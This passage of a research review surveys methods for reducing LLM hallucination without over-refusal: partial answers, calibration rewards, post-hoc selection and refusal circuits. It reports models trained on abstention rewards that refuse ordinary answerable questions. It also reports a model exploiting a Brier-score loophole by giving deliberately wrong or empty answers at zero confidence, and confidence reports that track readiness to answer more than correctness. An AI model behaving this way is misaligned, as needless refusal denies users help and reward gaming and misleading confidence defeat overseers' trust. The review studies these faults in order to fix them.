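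The headline accuracy doesn't show this loss, because it counts a long answer as correct only if every claim in it is correct, and an answer with no claims, such as a refusal, also counts as correct. By that measure, Qwen3-4B improved from 5.0% to 44.2% on the biographies. The trained model refused about 30% of these questions, so refusals could account for most of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers informative. Rewarding the number of claims made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests. Rewarding answers that a language model rated as more informative than the original model's did not noticeably increase the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect the judging model rated the shorter answers higher because the original model's answers contained so many errors.

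### Removing only the unreliable parts

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to answer in part. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, build the training examples from the model's own answers:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A program or another model splits them into fragments, such as facts, steps of a proof or lines of code.
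3. A larger model compares the fragments with a reference answer.
4. In biographies, the researchers delete the wrong facts. In mathematics, medicine and programming, where later fragments may depend on earlier ones, they replace everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here".

The developer controls how cautious the model becomes by choosing which sampled answers to train on. An answer with more errors has less text left after the deletions, so training on it makes the model more cautious. For Daniel the Stylite, the most cautious example gives only the date of his death. The middle one adds that he was a Christian saint born around 409, and the least cautious also gives his feast day.

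With the cautious setting, Llama 3 70B's average correctness across the four subjects was 87%, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. But its answers contained only 25% of the fragments needed for a complete answer, about 53% as many as after standard fine-tuning. Very roughly, if complete answers needed 100 fragments, the standard model would give 47 correct fragments and 45 wrong ones, while the cautious model would give 25 correct and 4 wrong. The cautious model would avoid about two wrong fragments for each correct one it lost.

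Partial answers worked better than all-or-nothing refusal. Franzmeyer and colleagues compared HALT with training the same model either to answer in full or to abstain entirely. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness, which is low if either one is low. HALT scored higher in all four subjects, with the widest margin in programming (0.41 versus 0.19). But it clearly beat standard fine-tuning only in biographies (0.33 versus 0.26).

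In a variant of HALT, the model keeps the doubtful fragments but marks them as uncertain, so users can check them. In mathematics, medicine and programming, its answers were about as complete as those from standard fine-tuning, and the unmarked parts were about as reliable as HALT's usual answers.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

Users who get a refusal know that something is missing and can look elsewhere. When an answer omits a fact, it can still look complete, and users may notice the gap only if they already know what belongs there.

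Language models used as graders have a similar difficulty. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models are poor at detecting text removed from a document, especially when little is missing. Inserting a marker at each gap helped substantially. HALT's "Unsure from here" may help readers in the same way, but it usually drops wrong facts from biographies without a marker.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examined errors that language models flagged in AI-written clinical notes. Further checking confirmed 32.2% of the flagged wrong doses and 24.6% of the flagged fabrications, but only 6.1% of the flagged omissions. A grader can't quote an omitted detail from the note as it can an invented symptom.

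A grader can check for omissions more reliably with a list of what the answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) builds such a list from retrieved documents and weights each fact by its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. An answer's recall is the share of these facts it includes. In biographies, recall was between 3% and 11% for the six models tested, none of them a current frontier model.

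But rewarding recall alone causes the opposite fault. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with lists of points that a good answer should cover. A sentence counts toward their precision score only if it is correct and necessary, so errors and padding both lower the score.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length | Win rate against original model |
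|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Recall only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Recall and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar effect in clinical consultations, where training for coverage raised coverage by 5 points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28 points.

How the two scores are combined also matters. Ryu and colleagues rewarded the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When they used the ordinary average instead, recall reached only 26.2%, because higher precision could make up for missing content. If the question in the opening example called for twenty facts, the three safe claims would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 15%. The ordinary average of those scores is 58%, but their harmonic mean is only 26%. The longer answer would score 90% on either measure.

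## Separating confidence from the decision to answer

A reward for abstaining changes both how well a model answers and how often it answers, and the second effect can undo the first. Developers can separate the two by deciding after training when the model should withhold an answer. That decision needs an estimate of each answer's chance of being right, which the model can learn to report or a separate estimator can supply.

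### The Brier score and its loophole

The Brier score, which dates from 1950 and comes from weather forecasting, measures how good a confidence report is. It is the squared difference between the reported confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, so a developer can use 1 minus the score as a reward. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is

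1 − (c − q)² − q(1 − q).

The reported probability affects only the middle term, which is zero when c = q. Reporting the true probability therefore gives the highest score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The last term creates a loophole because it is zero both when the answer is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. A calibrated model whose answer is right with probability q = 0.3 gets an average reward of 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79. It could get 1 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting a confidence of 0. Whenever q is below 0.5, making the answer slightly less likely to be right raises the average reward.

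In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had reached 63% accuracy on HotpotQA through ordinary accuracy training and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to 0% because it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which earned a perfect Brier score. Rewarding only calibration is therefore another single-objective fix that fails.

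Adding a reward for right answers makes a plausible answer score higher than one that is surely wrong. With an extra α points for a right answer, a calibrated model scores αq + 1 − q(1 − q) on average. If α = 2, a model that is right 30% of the time scores 1.39, compared with 1 for a surely wrong answer. Damani and colleagues use α = 1, which still favors the better answer, by 1.09 to 1, but the incentive almost vanishes when both q and c are near 0. Che and colleagues therefore recommend an α above 1 in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

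The same repair does not work for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a confident error has no limit. With α = 1, a calibrated model would have to be right about 65% of the time to score higher than it would by giving an answer certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with five possible outcomes of unknown probability. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave a deliberately invalid answer nearly every time, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not collapse this way and reached 59.5% accuracy.

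### Training the report

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing none, one or both of the passages needed to answer each question. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), combines the Brier score with the reward for correct answers. The table compares RLCR with ordinary accuracy training, using confidence either reported by the trained model or predicted by a second model of the same size trained as a classifier.

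| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy only, own report | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy only, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

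RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point but made the model's reported confidence far more useful. After accuracy training alone, the model reported a confidence above 0.9 for almost every answer, so its reports were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities that this model gave the words of its answers could still separate right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's reports. However, these probabilities were badly calibrated and transferred less well to the other question sets.

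Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the accuracy-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of RLCR raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened the replies by more than half.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the loophole in another way. The model first gives an answer, and training changes only the confidence it reports for that answer, on a scale from 0 to 10. Because the reward is not used to train the answer, the model cannot learn to increase its reward by answering worse, so the logarithmic score is safe to use. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

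Preserving answer accuracy does not guarantee useful confidence scores. When Damani and colleagues restricted Brier training to the analysis and confidence in the same way, accuracy on HotpotQA held at 62.0%, but the confidence scores had an AUROC of only 0.53. They suspect that the accuracy-trained model was a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other.

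### One training run for every penalty

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried a more direct approach. They stated a confidence threshold t in each training prompt, chosen at random between 0 and 1, and set the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t). They wanted one model to learn to answer at whatever threshold the user stated, but its refusal rate hardly depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

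They then removed the threshold from the prompt and had the model report a confidence c instead. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, so that answering pays when the chance of being right is above t. If the developer withholds every answer with c below t, and all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average reward is

1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer, and −c² for a wrong one.

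This is exactly the reward Damani and colleagues use, correctness plus the Brier score. Their reward is therefore an average over every error penalty a developer might choose, so one training run can serve all of them. After training, the developer chooses a penalty λ and sets the confidence threshold for answering at λ/(1 + λ).

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. It solved 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after ordinary accuracy training, and the AUROC of its confidence reports was 0.90 rather than 0.79. GPT-5 solved 68.0%, but its AUROC was only 0.71. The comparison with GPT-5 favors the small model, which was trained to report its confidence in mathematics, whereas GPT-5 was only prompted to do so.

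The skill transferred only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70, which supports Wu and colleagues' claim that a model can learn to judge its answers in one field and apply that skill in another. They also point out that its calibration error, 0.46, was similar to that of some frontier models. But the model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so with an error that large its average confidence must have been around 50%. A user who took its stated confidence literally would accept many false answers.

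The method can also mark doubtful steps within a long answer instead of withholding the whole answer. Training data usually shows only whether the final answer is right, so Wu and colleagues had to combine the confidence of the individual steps into one number. Multiplying them works badly for judging steps, because the result may be accurate for the whole answer while every step still seems fairly safe. For example, ten steps at 80% each give 11%. Taking the lowest value instead pushes the model to give the weakest step a low confidence. On BeyondAIME, this gave an AUROC of 0.79 for individual steps, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 before training.

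### Why the report does not collapse

Training with an error penalty can make a model refuse everything because the training signal to answer weakens as answers become rare. Che and colleagues show that training a confidence report avoids this problem. If the model reports confidence c on a question it answers correctly with probability q, the expected Brier reward changes with c at a rate of 2(q − c), which is zero only when c equals q. For a question the model gets right 90% of the time, the signal to raise c is strongest when the model reports 0. The model also answers every question during training, so every attempt provides new evidence about q.

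In the simulation where the penalty-trained model ended up refusing every question, another model learned to report its confidence and applied the threshold for answering afterwards. It answered 44.2% of the questions, close to the best policy's 46.9%, and earned 97% of the best possible score.

A proper score is not sufficient by itself. The reward must also never be flat over a range of confidence the model can reach. When Che and colleagues made the Brier reward constant for all reports below the threshold, the learned confidence moved to the threshold and stayed there, because changing it below that point had no effect on the reward.

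They then trained the two Qwen2.5 models with α = 2 on the same mixture of questions that had made them refuse everything. Coverage and accuracy both rose in three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

Unlike RLCR, this repair took the confidence from a small linear readout of the model's internal state rather than from a number that the model wrote. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test written confidence reports, and there is some reason to doubt such reports.

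### What stated confidence measures

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's stated confidence better predicts the correctness of its answer or its later choice to show that answer. Each of eight models first answered a question and stated its confidence, without knowing that a second stage would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know".

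Models' stated confidence predicted their choice to answer or abstain better than it predicted whether their answers were correct. Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence scale, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. The probabilities that models gave to the answer options showed no reliable gap of this kind.

A model's confidence can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it only estimates whether the answer is right. If that estimate is rough and the model abstains whenever it is low, confidence will predict abstention almost perfectly but correctness only roughly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed from stated confidence whatever the option probabilities could already explain. In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64,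 but not correctness, at 0.49. Part of these models' stated confidence apparently reflects a readiness to answer that is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

The argument assumes that option probabilities measure the evidence for an answer well. This assumption is reasonable for those four models, whose option probabilities predicted correctness better than their stated confidence did. It is weaker for the reasoning models, whose stated confidence was the better predictor in four of seven comparisons, although the gap itself was just as large.

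Measurements of one model's internal state support the same conclusion. A simple classifier using Gemma 4's internal state just after it had answered predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting that state along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

Kumaran tested general-purpose models that had not been trained with RLCR or a similar method. The results are therefore more useful for explaining why untrained reports are poor than as evidence against training them. In the two experiments on trained reports for factual questions, the AUROC rose from below 0.6 to 0.69 in one and 0.86 in the other. Neither experiment tested whether the trained reports still predict a model's choices better than they predict its accuracy. That test would show how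 far training had replaced a signal of the model's choices with a signal of its accuracy.

### Training for accuracy and selecting afterwards

In the second approach, a separate estimator, rather than the model's own report, determines which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues, who retrained TruthRL with several abstention rewards, propose this method and call it TAPS, for "train for accuracy, then post-hoc select". Training rewards only accuracy, giving 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which is the kind of reward that teaches a model to guess. The estimator then scores each answer, and the system withholds those below a threshold.

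Two of the tested estimators matter most here. Semantic entropy samples ten more answers to the question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. A probe is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state at the end of its answer. Fitting a probe requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong, but using it afterwards adds almost no computation.

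A model trained to abstain has a single coverage, whereas an estimator can produce any coverage by moving its threshold. To compare the two at equal coverage, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the estimator lets through exactly as many answers as the abstention-trained model gives. They then split the risk into the contributions of answering and distinguishing ability:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − G_dis × (1 − c)/c

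Here c is coverage, not confidence, and r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers every question. G_ans measures answering ability. It is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, then divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis measures distinguishing ability. It is the share of unanswered questions that the starting model had got wrong.

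For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, TruthRL had a lower risk than semantic entropy because it corrected errors, not because it was better at choosing which answers to withhold. Per 1,000 questions, the starting model gave about 398 wrong answers. TruthRL withheld answers to 273 questions, 235 of which the starting model had got wrong, and training corrected a net 45 errors among the rest. That left 118 wrong answers among the 727 it gave, a risk of 16%. Semantic entropy, applied to the starting model at the same coverage, withheld 237 wrong answers but corrected none, which left 161 wrong answers, a risk of 22%.

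TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing which questions not to answer, and its whole advantage came from better answers. The same was true on average over nine combinations of model and question set. The starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy. A weaker estimator, the average probability of the answer's words, reached only 59.5%, so a comparison with that alone would have made abstention training look much better at choosing what to decline than it is. This split scores TruthRL's refusals against the starting model's answers, so a refusal counts as correct even if training had since taught the model the answer.

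### How the two methods compare

The table gives the average risk over the nine combinations. Each row compares three systems at the coverage of the method named on the left.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Starting model with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 23.61% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.33% | 30.97% | 25.88% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.93% | 31.29% | 26.04% |
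| TruthRL, abstention reward 0.5 | 28.08% | 31.40% | 25.95% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 24.63% | 22.55% |

R-Tuning did worse than leaving the original model unchanged and withholding its least consistent answers. R-Tuning may have taught the model to express doubt, but a consistency threshold on the original model did this better, without the risk of damaging the model's knowledge.

TruthRL's results were much closer to those of TAPS. TAPS with a probe had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk averaged 1.5 percentage points lower across all 27. The difference varied widely by model. On Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, TAPS had the lower risk in all nine comparisons, by about 5 points on average. On the other two models, it had the lower risk in 8 of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher. The three versions of TruthRL also behaved very similarly, so the 27 comparisons are not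 fully independent.

That similarity is an argument for TAPS. Changing TruthRL's abstention reward hardly moved its coverage, whereas TAPS can reach any coverage without retraining. In a finer series of runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the reward changed coverage abruptly rather than gradually. When an abstention scored −1, the same as an error, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, and raising the reward further, up to 0, made little additional difference.

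Zhang and colleagues tried adding an estimator to TruthRL with Qwen3-8B. At low coverage, the combination sometimes had a lower risk than TAPS. But the estimator can only withhold more answers, not recover ones the model never gave.

### What accuracy training does to confidence

Training for accuracy raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points and lowered the risk in 81 of 90 comparisons at equal coverage, but it often made the model's own confidence signals less reliable, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. On Natural Questions, at R-Tuning's coverage, Llama's risk with semantic entropy rose from 32.1% before accuracy training to 34.8% after it, even though its overall accuracy had improved. This is probably because training on a right-or-wrong reward makes a model repeat the same answer more consistently whether or not it is right, which makes agreement between samples a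 weaker sign of correctness.

A probe refitted after training largely avoided this, lowering the risk from 31.5% to 28.3% in the same test. Accuracy training damages the outward signs of doubt more than the information behind them. The model's internal state evidently still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, and the answer probabilities in Damani and colleagues' accuracy-trained model suggest the same.

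The probe has its own weakness, which Zhang and colleagues could not have detected because they trained and tested each system on the same question set. Studies that also tested unfamiliar questions let us compare a trained report with a separate estimator. The table gives the AUROC of each, using the better classifier where Damani and colleagues tried more than one.

| Study and training questions | Report, same kind of question | Estimator, same kind | Report, other questions | Estimator, other questions |
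|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Wu and colleagues, mathematics | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

On familiar questions, neither a trained report nor an estimator is clearly better. On unfamiliar questions, the trained report did better in three of the four cases, and the estimator in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' test was hardly better than chance. The exception is Wu and colleagues' estimator, a network that PPO trains anyway to predict the reward, although its calibration on those questions was worse than the report's. A developer who knows what users will ask can fit a probe to those questions. For a general assistant, a trained report looks safer, but all these experiments used models with fewer than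 10 billion parameters.

### One objective or two components

TAPS succeeds even though it trains its model with a reward that counts an abstention as an error, the same objective that causes so much trouble elsewhere. Used alone, the model answers every question, including those it is bound to get wrong. Accuracy is a safe objective here because a second component filters the model's guesses before they reach the user, and someone has to choose that component's threshold with both hallucination and needless abstention in mind.

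RLCR follows the same principle within a single model. Its reward combines a correctness term for the answer with a Brier term for the stated confidence. Removing the Brier term makes the model express certainty about every answer again, while training without the correctness term no longer pushes it to answer correctly. Both designs apply the error penalty only after training, as a confidence threshold, so the penalty cannot teach the model to avoid hard questions.

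The results also indicate that much over-refusal comes from how developers train abstention, since the starting models already contained signals that could match TruthRL's choices. The remaining problem is the quality of those signals. Even with semantic entropy, about 15% of the answers the system withheld were right, and no threshold would have separated them from the wrong ones.

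## How models decide internally whether to answer or refuse

Whether a model can answer a question is often clearer from its internal state than from its replies. Researchers have begun to trace how that state leads to an answer or a refusal. If a single internal setting controlled how readily a model answers, any change that reduced hallucinations would increase unnecessary refusals, and vice versa. If several mechanisms contribute, developers may be able to correct the two faults separately.

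### A default of declining

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers divided its internal activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to appear with one recognizable concept, and traced which features led to a given word in the reply.

When the model was used as a plain text predictor to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it did not know the name and guessed pickleball. When it was asked in a chat which sport he plays, it apologized and said it could not find a record of such a sports figure.

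A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. The chat format activates these features by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model replies "Basketball".

The researchers could produce either fault by changing the "known answer" features. When they strengthened these features in a question about Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in a question about Michael Jordan sometimes led the model to reply with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

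This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated several "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers weakened those features enough, the model refused.

Anthropic cautions that these features are only part of the explanation. The researchers had to change them by large amounts compared with their normal activity, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan.

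### Recognition that predates chat training

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar mechanism in open models. They asked the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

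They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. One direction was active for known names in all four categories, and another for unknown names. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name direction, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name one.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these directions affect refusal by asking the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name direction raised refusals to almost 100%, and removing it from the model's weights greatly reduced them. Strengthening the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly. All these effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

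The autoencoders were trained only on the base model, the version before chat training. The ability to recognize names therefore came from pretraining, and chat training apparently connected it to refusal. This could help explain why a small amount of training can change how often a model abstains across many subjects, as in Li and Gu's experiment with a single problem about a phone call.

The unknown-name direction also interferes with recall. Strengthening it made the parts of the model that look up facts attend less to the name, even for known names. If a model wrongly classifies a name as unknown, forcing it to answer may therefore reveal less than it has learned.

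### Why recognizing a name is not enough

Whether a model refuses a question depends on the kind of fact requested as well as on whether it recognizes the name. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on invented names and 15 kinds of fact. The models made up answers more often when a simple linear formula could convert the internal representation of a name into that of the answer, with a correlation of 0.58 to 0.84 depending on the model. A likely reason is that such a formula produces some answer for any name, while other facts have to be stored individually.

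Role-play can also affect whether a model answers. Another post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that having the model play a child strengthened an "I don't know" feature, even though the model normally knew the answer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that abstains whenever a name is unfamiliar would withhold more answers about rare names.

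Models also have internal signs of doubt that are not tied to names. Ferrando and colleagues examined questions that Gemma 2B, an older chat model, had answered rather than refused. One direction in the model's internal state just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, so the model had answered even when its internal state gave some indication that it might be wrong. In ordinary text, the same direction responded to passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

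### Measuring the choice before the first word

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or refuses. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, each half answerable and half unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ have no known answer, those in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer in the accompanying passage, and those in MuSiQue lack one of the documents needed to work out the answer.

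Before a model writes a word, it gives every possible first token (a word or word fragment) a score. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and counted all others as answering. They then calculated

margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token.

A positive margin favours answering. Its sign matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

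The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, yet it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions and abstaining on 29% of the answerable ones. Models differed widely in which error they made more often. Qwen 3.5 9B wrongly favoured answering on 11% of the unanswerable questions and abstaining on 45% of the answerable ones, while the figures for Ministral 3 14B were 36% and 9%. Their AUROCs were fairly close (0.82 and 0.88), so most of this contrast comes from their different thresholds.

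### Finding the components

A language model consists of layers, each containing attention heads, which move information between words, and a block that processes each position separately. The model adds up the outputs of all these components, so the margin is roughly the sum of their contributions. Nguyen and colleagues identified the important ones in four steps:

1. Select the 72 to 87 components in each model whose contributions differ most between answerable and unanswerable questions.
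2. Give each component a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (on). Adjust the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. Continue the adjustment in two separate runs, one with added pressure to turn every component on and the other with pressure to turn every component off.
4. Label a component "commitment-promoting" if it stays on despite the pressure to turn off, and "abstention-promoting" if it stays off despite the pressure to turn on. Discard the rest.

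The remaining components made up a median of 5.2% of each model. The commitment-promoting ones tended to be in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push towards answering builds up first and that the abstention-promoting components often act too late and too weakly to reverse it.

The labels are misleading, however. Removing the commitment-promoting components should make a model abstain more, but models switched from abstaining to answering on an average of 31.7% of questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%. The AUROC also fell by 0.17. The procedure groups components by whether they help separate answerable from unanswerable questions, not by whether they push towards answering or abstaining. A component that pushes towards answering on every question still counts as abstention-promoting if it pushes harder on the unanswerable ones.

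### Amplifying each group

Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied the outputs of each group of components. The table gives average error rates for unchanged outputs and for outputs multiplied by 3. False answers are shown as a share of unanswerable questions, and false abstentions as a share of answerable ones.

| Components amplified | False answers | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
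| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

The two error rates add up to 61–63% in every row. At this strength, amplification acted much like changing the threshold.

The results were no longer symmetrical when the components were amplified by a factor of 1,000. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components reduced false abstentions to about 1%, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones left false answers at 26%, close to where they started. A model rescales its internal state to a standard size before each layer, so a component amplified this much outweighs everything else. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the commitment-promoting components can produce an answer by themselves, while the abstention-promoting ones cannot guarantee an abstention.

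Only 17 tokens count as abstaining and tens of thousands count as answering, so a model whose internal state is badly disrupted will probably appear to favour answering. This could be a simpler explanation for why extreme amplification of either group led to answers, and perhaps also for why removing the commitment-promoting components did. The asymmetry also isn't universal, because in Ferrando and colleagues' smaller Gemma model, inducing refusals was much easier than preventing them.

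### Reading the components separately

The margin is only the sum of the components' contributions, so it can hide disagreement between them. In one example, Llama 3.2 3B answered "Yes" to an open research question about monitoring multiple sclerosis. The margin was 7.9, and a single component contributed 8.3, outweighing many others that pushed towards abstaining.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the separate contributions to decide whether the model should answer. It was right on 81.4% of test questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and false abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the classifier's rate of false answers, but readers can calculate it from the other two figures because the test sets are balanced.

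| Question set | False abstentions | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 24% → 7% | 35% → 8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 25% → 12% | 42% → 39% |
| MuSiQue | 47% → 19% | 12% → 26% |
| Average | 32% → 13% | 30% → 25% |

Both faults fell on average, but the drop in false answers came almost entirely from KUQ. On MuSiQue, where the models had abstained on nearly half of the answerable questions, the classifier more than doubled the rate of false answers.

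Some of the gain may have come from the threshold, which the researchers tuned for the classifier but left at zero for the margin. The classifier also distinguished the questions better, with an average AUROC of 0.86 against 0.78 for the margin on the same test questions. A classifier using the same number of randomly chosen components reached only 0.76, so the choice of components mattered. But HaMI, an existing detector that uses the model's full internal state, reached 0.84, so most of the useful information was available without identifying a circuit.

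The classifier was also an average of 6.9 percentage points more accurate than the margin on two question sets it was not trained on. All of these tests used questions that nobody could answer from the information given, so they don't show whether the same components respond when an answer exists but the model doesn't know it.

### Refusing out of ignorance and refusing for safety

Models refuse some requests because they lack the knowledge to answer and others because answering could cause harm, often in similar words. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* tested whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one set, for example, one prompt might request the phone number of someone who does not exist, and another the private number of a real person. The other two prompts are nearly identical but have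 neither problem, so the model should answer them.

For each of the two kinds of refusal, the researchers measured how a model's internal state shifted between prompts it refused and matching prompts it answered. They tested three models, each with and without extra refusal training. The two shifts were most alike at a layer between a quarter and halfway through the model, where their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). This layer comes well before the output wording is determined, so the similarity is unlikely to come only from both kinds of refusal starting with an apology.

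The two kinds of refusal separated sharply only in the last layers, where safety refusals moved towards words like "illegal" and "privacy", and knowledge refusals towards words like "presently". The researchers interpret this to mean that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

The overlap between safety refusals and knowledge refusals was uneven. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals was right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts, but one trained on knowledge refusals was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers kept only prompts that all six models refused or answered as intended, so these figures describe clear-cut cases.

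If the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism, training one should affect the other. The researchers used CRaFT to teach models to refuse questions they lack the knowledge to answer, and the FalseReject data to teach them to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones that look dangerous. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and on the harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Training | Trivia: right | Trivia: wrong | Trivia: refused | Harmless prompts refused |
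|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge only | 51.6% | 8.7% | 39.7% | 59.6% |
| Safety only | 48.5% | 19.2% | 32.3% | 12.4% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2% | 8.3% | 49.5% | 74.8% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5% | 12.0% | 30.5% | 15.2% |

Knowledge training alone more than doubled refusals of harmless prompts in one model, but the effect depends on the model. It raised them from 35% to 55% in Qwen2.5-7B and lowered them from 83% to 69% in Gemma 2 9B. Safety training alone nearly doubled refusals of trivia questions without reducing wrong answers much.

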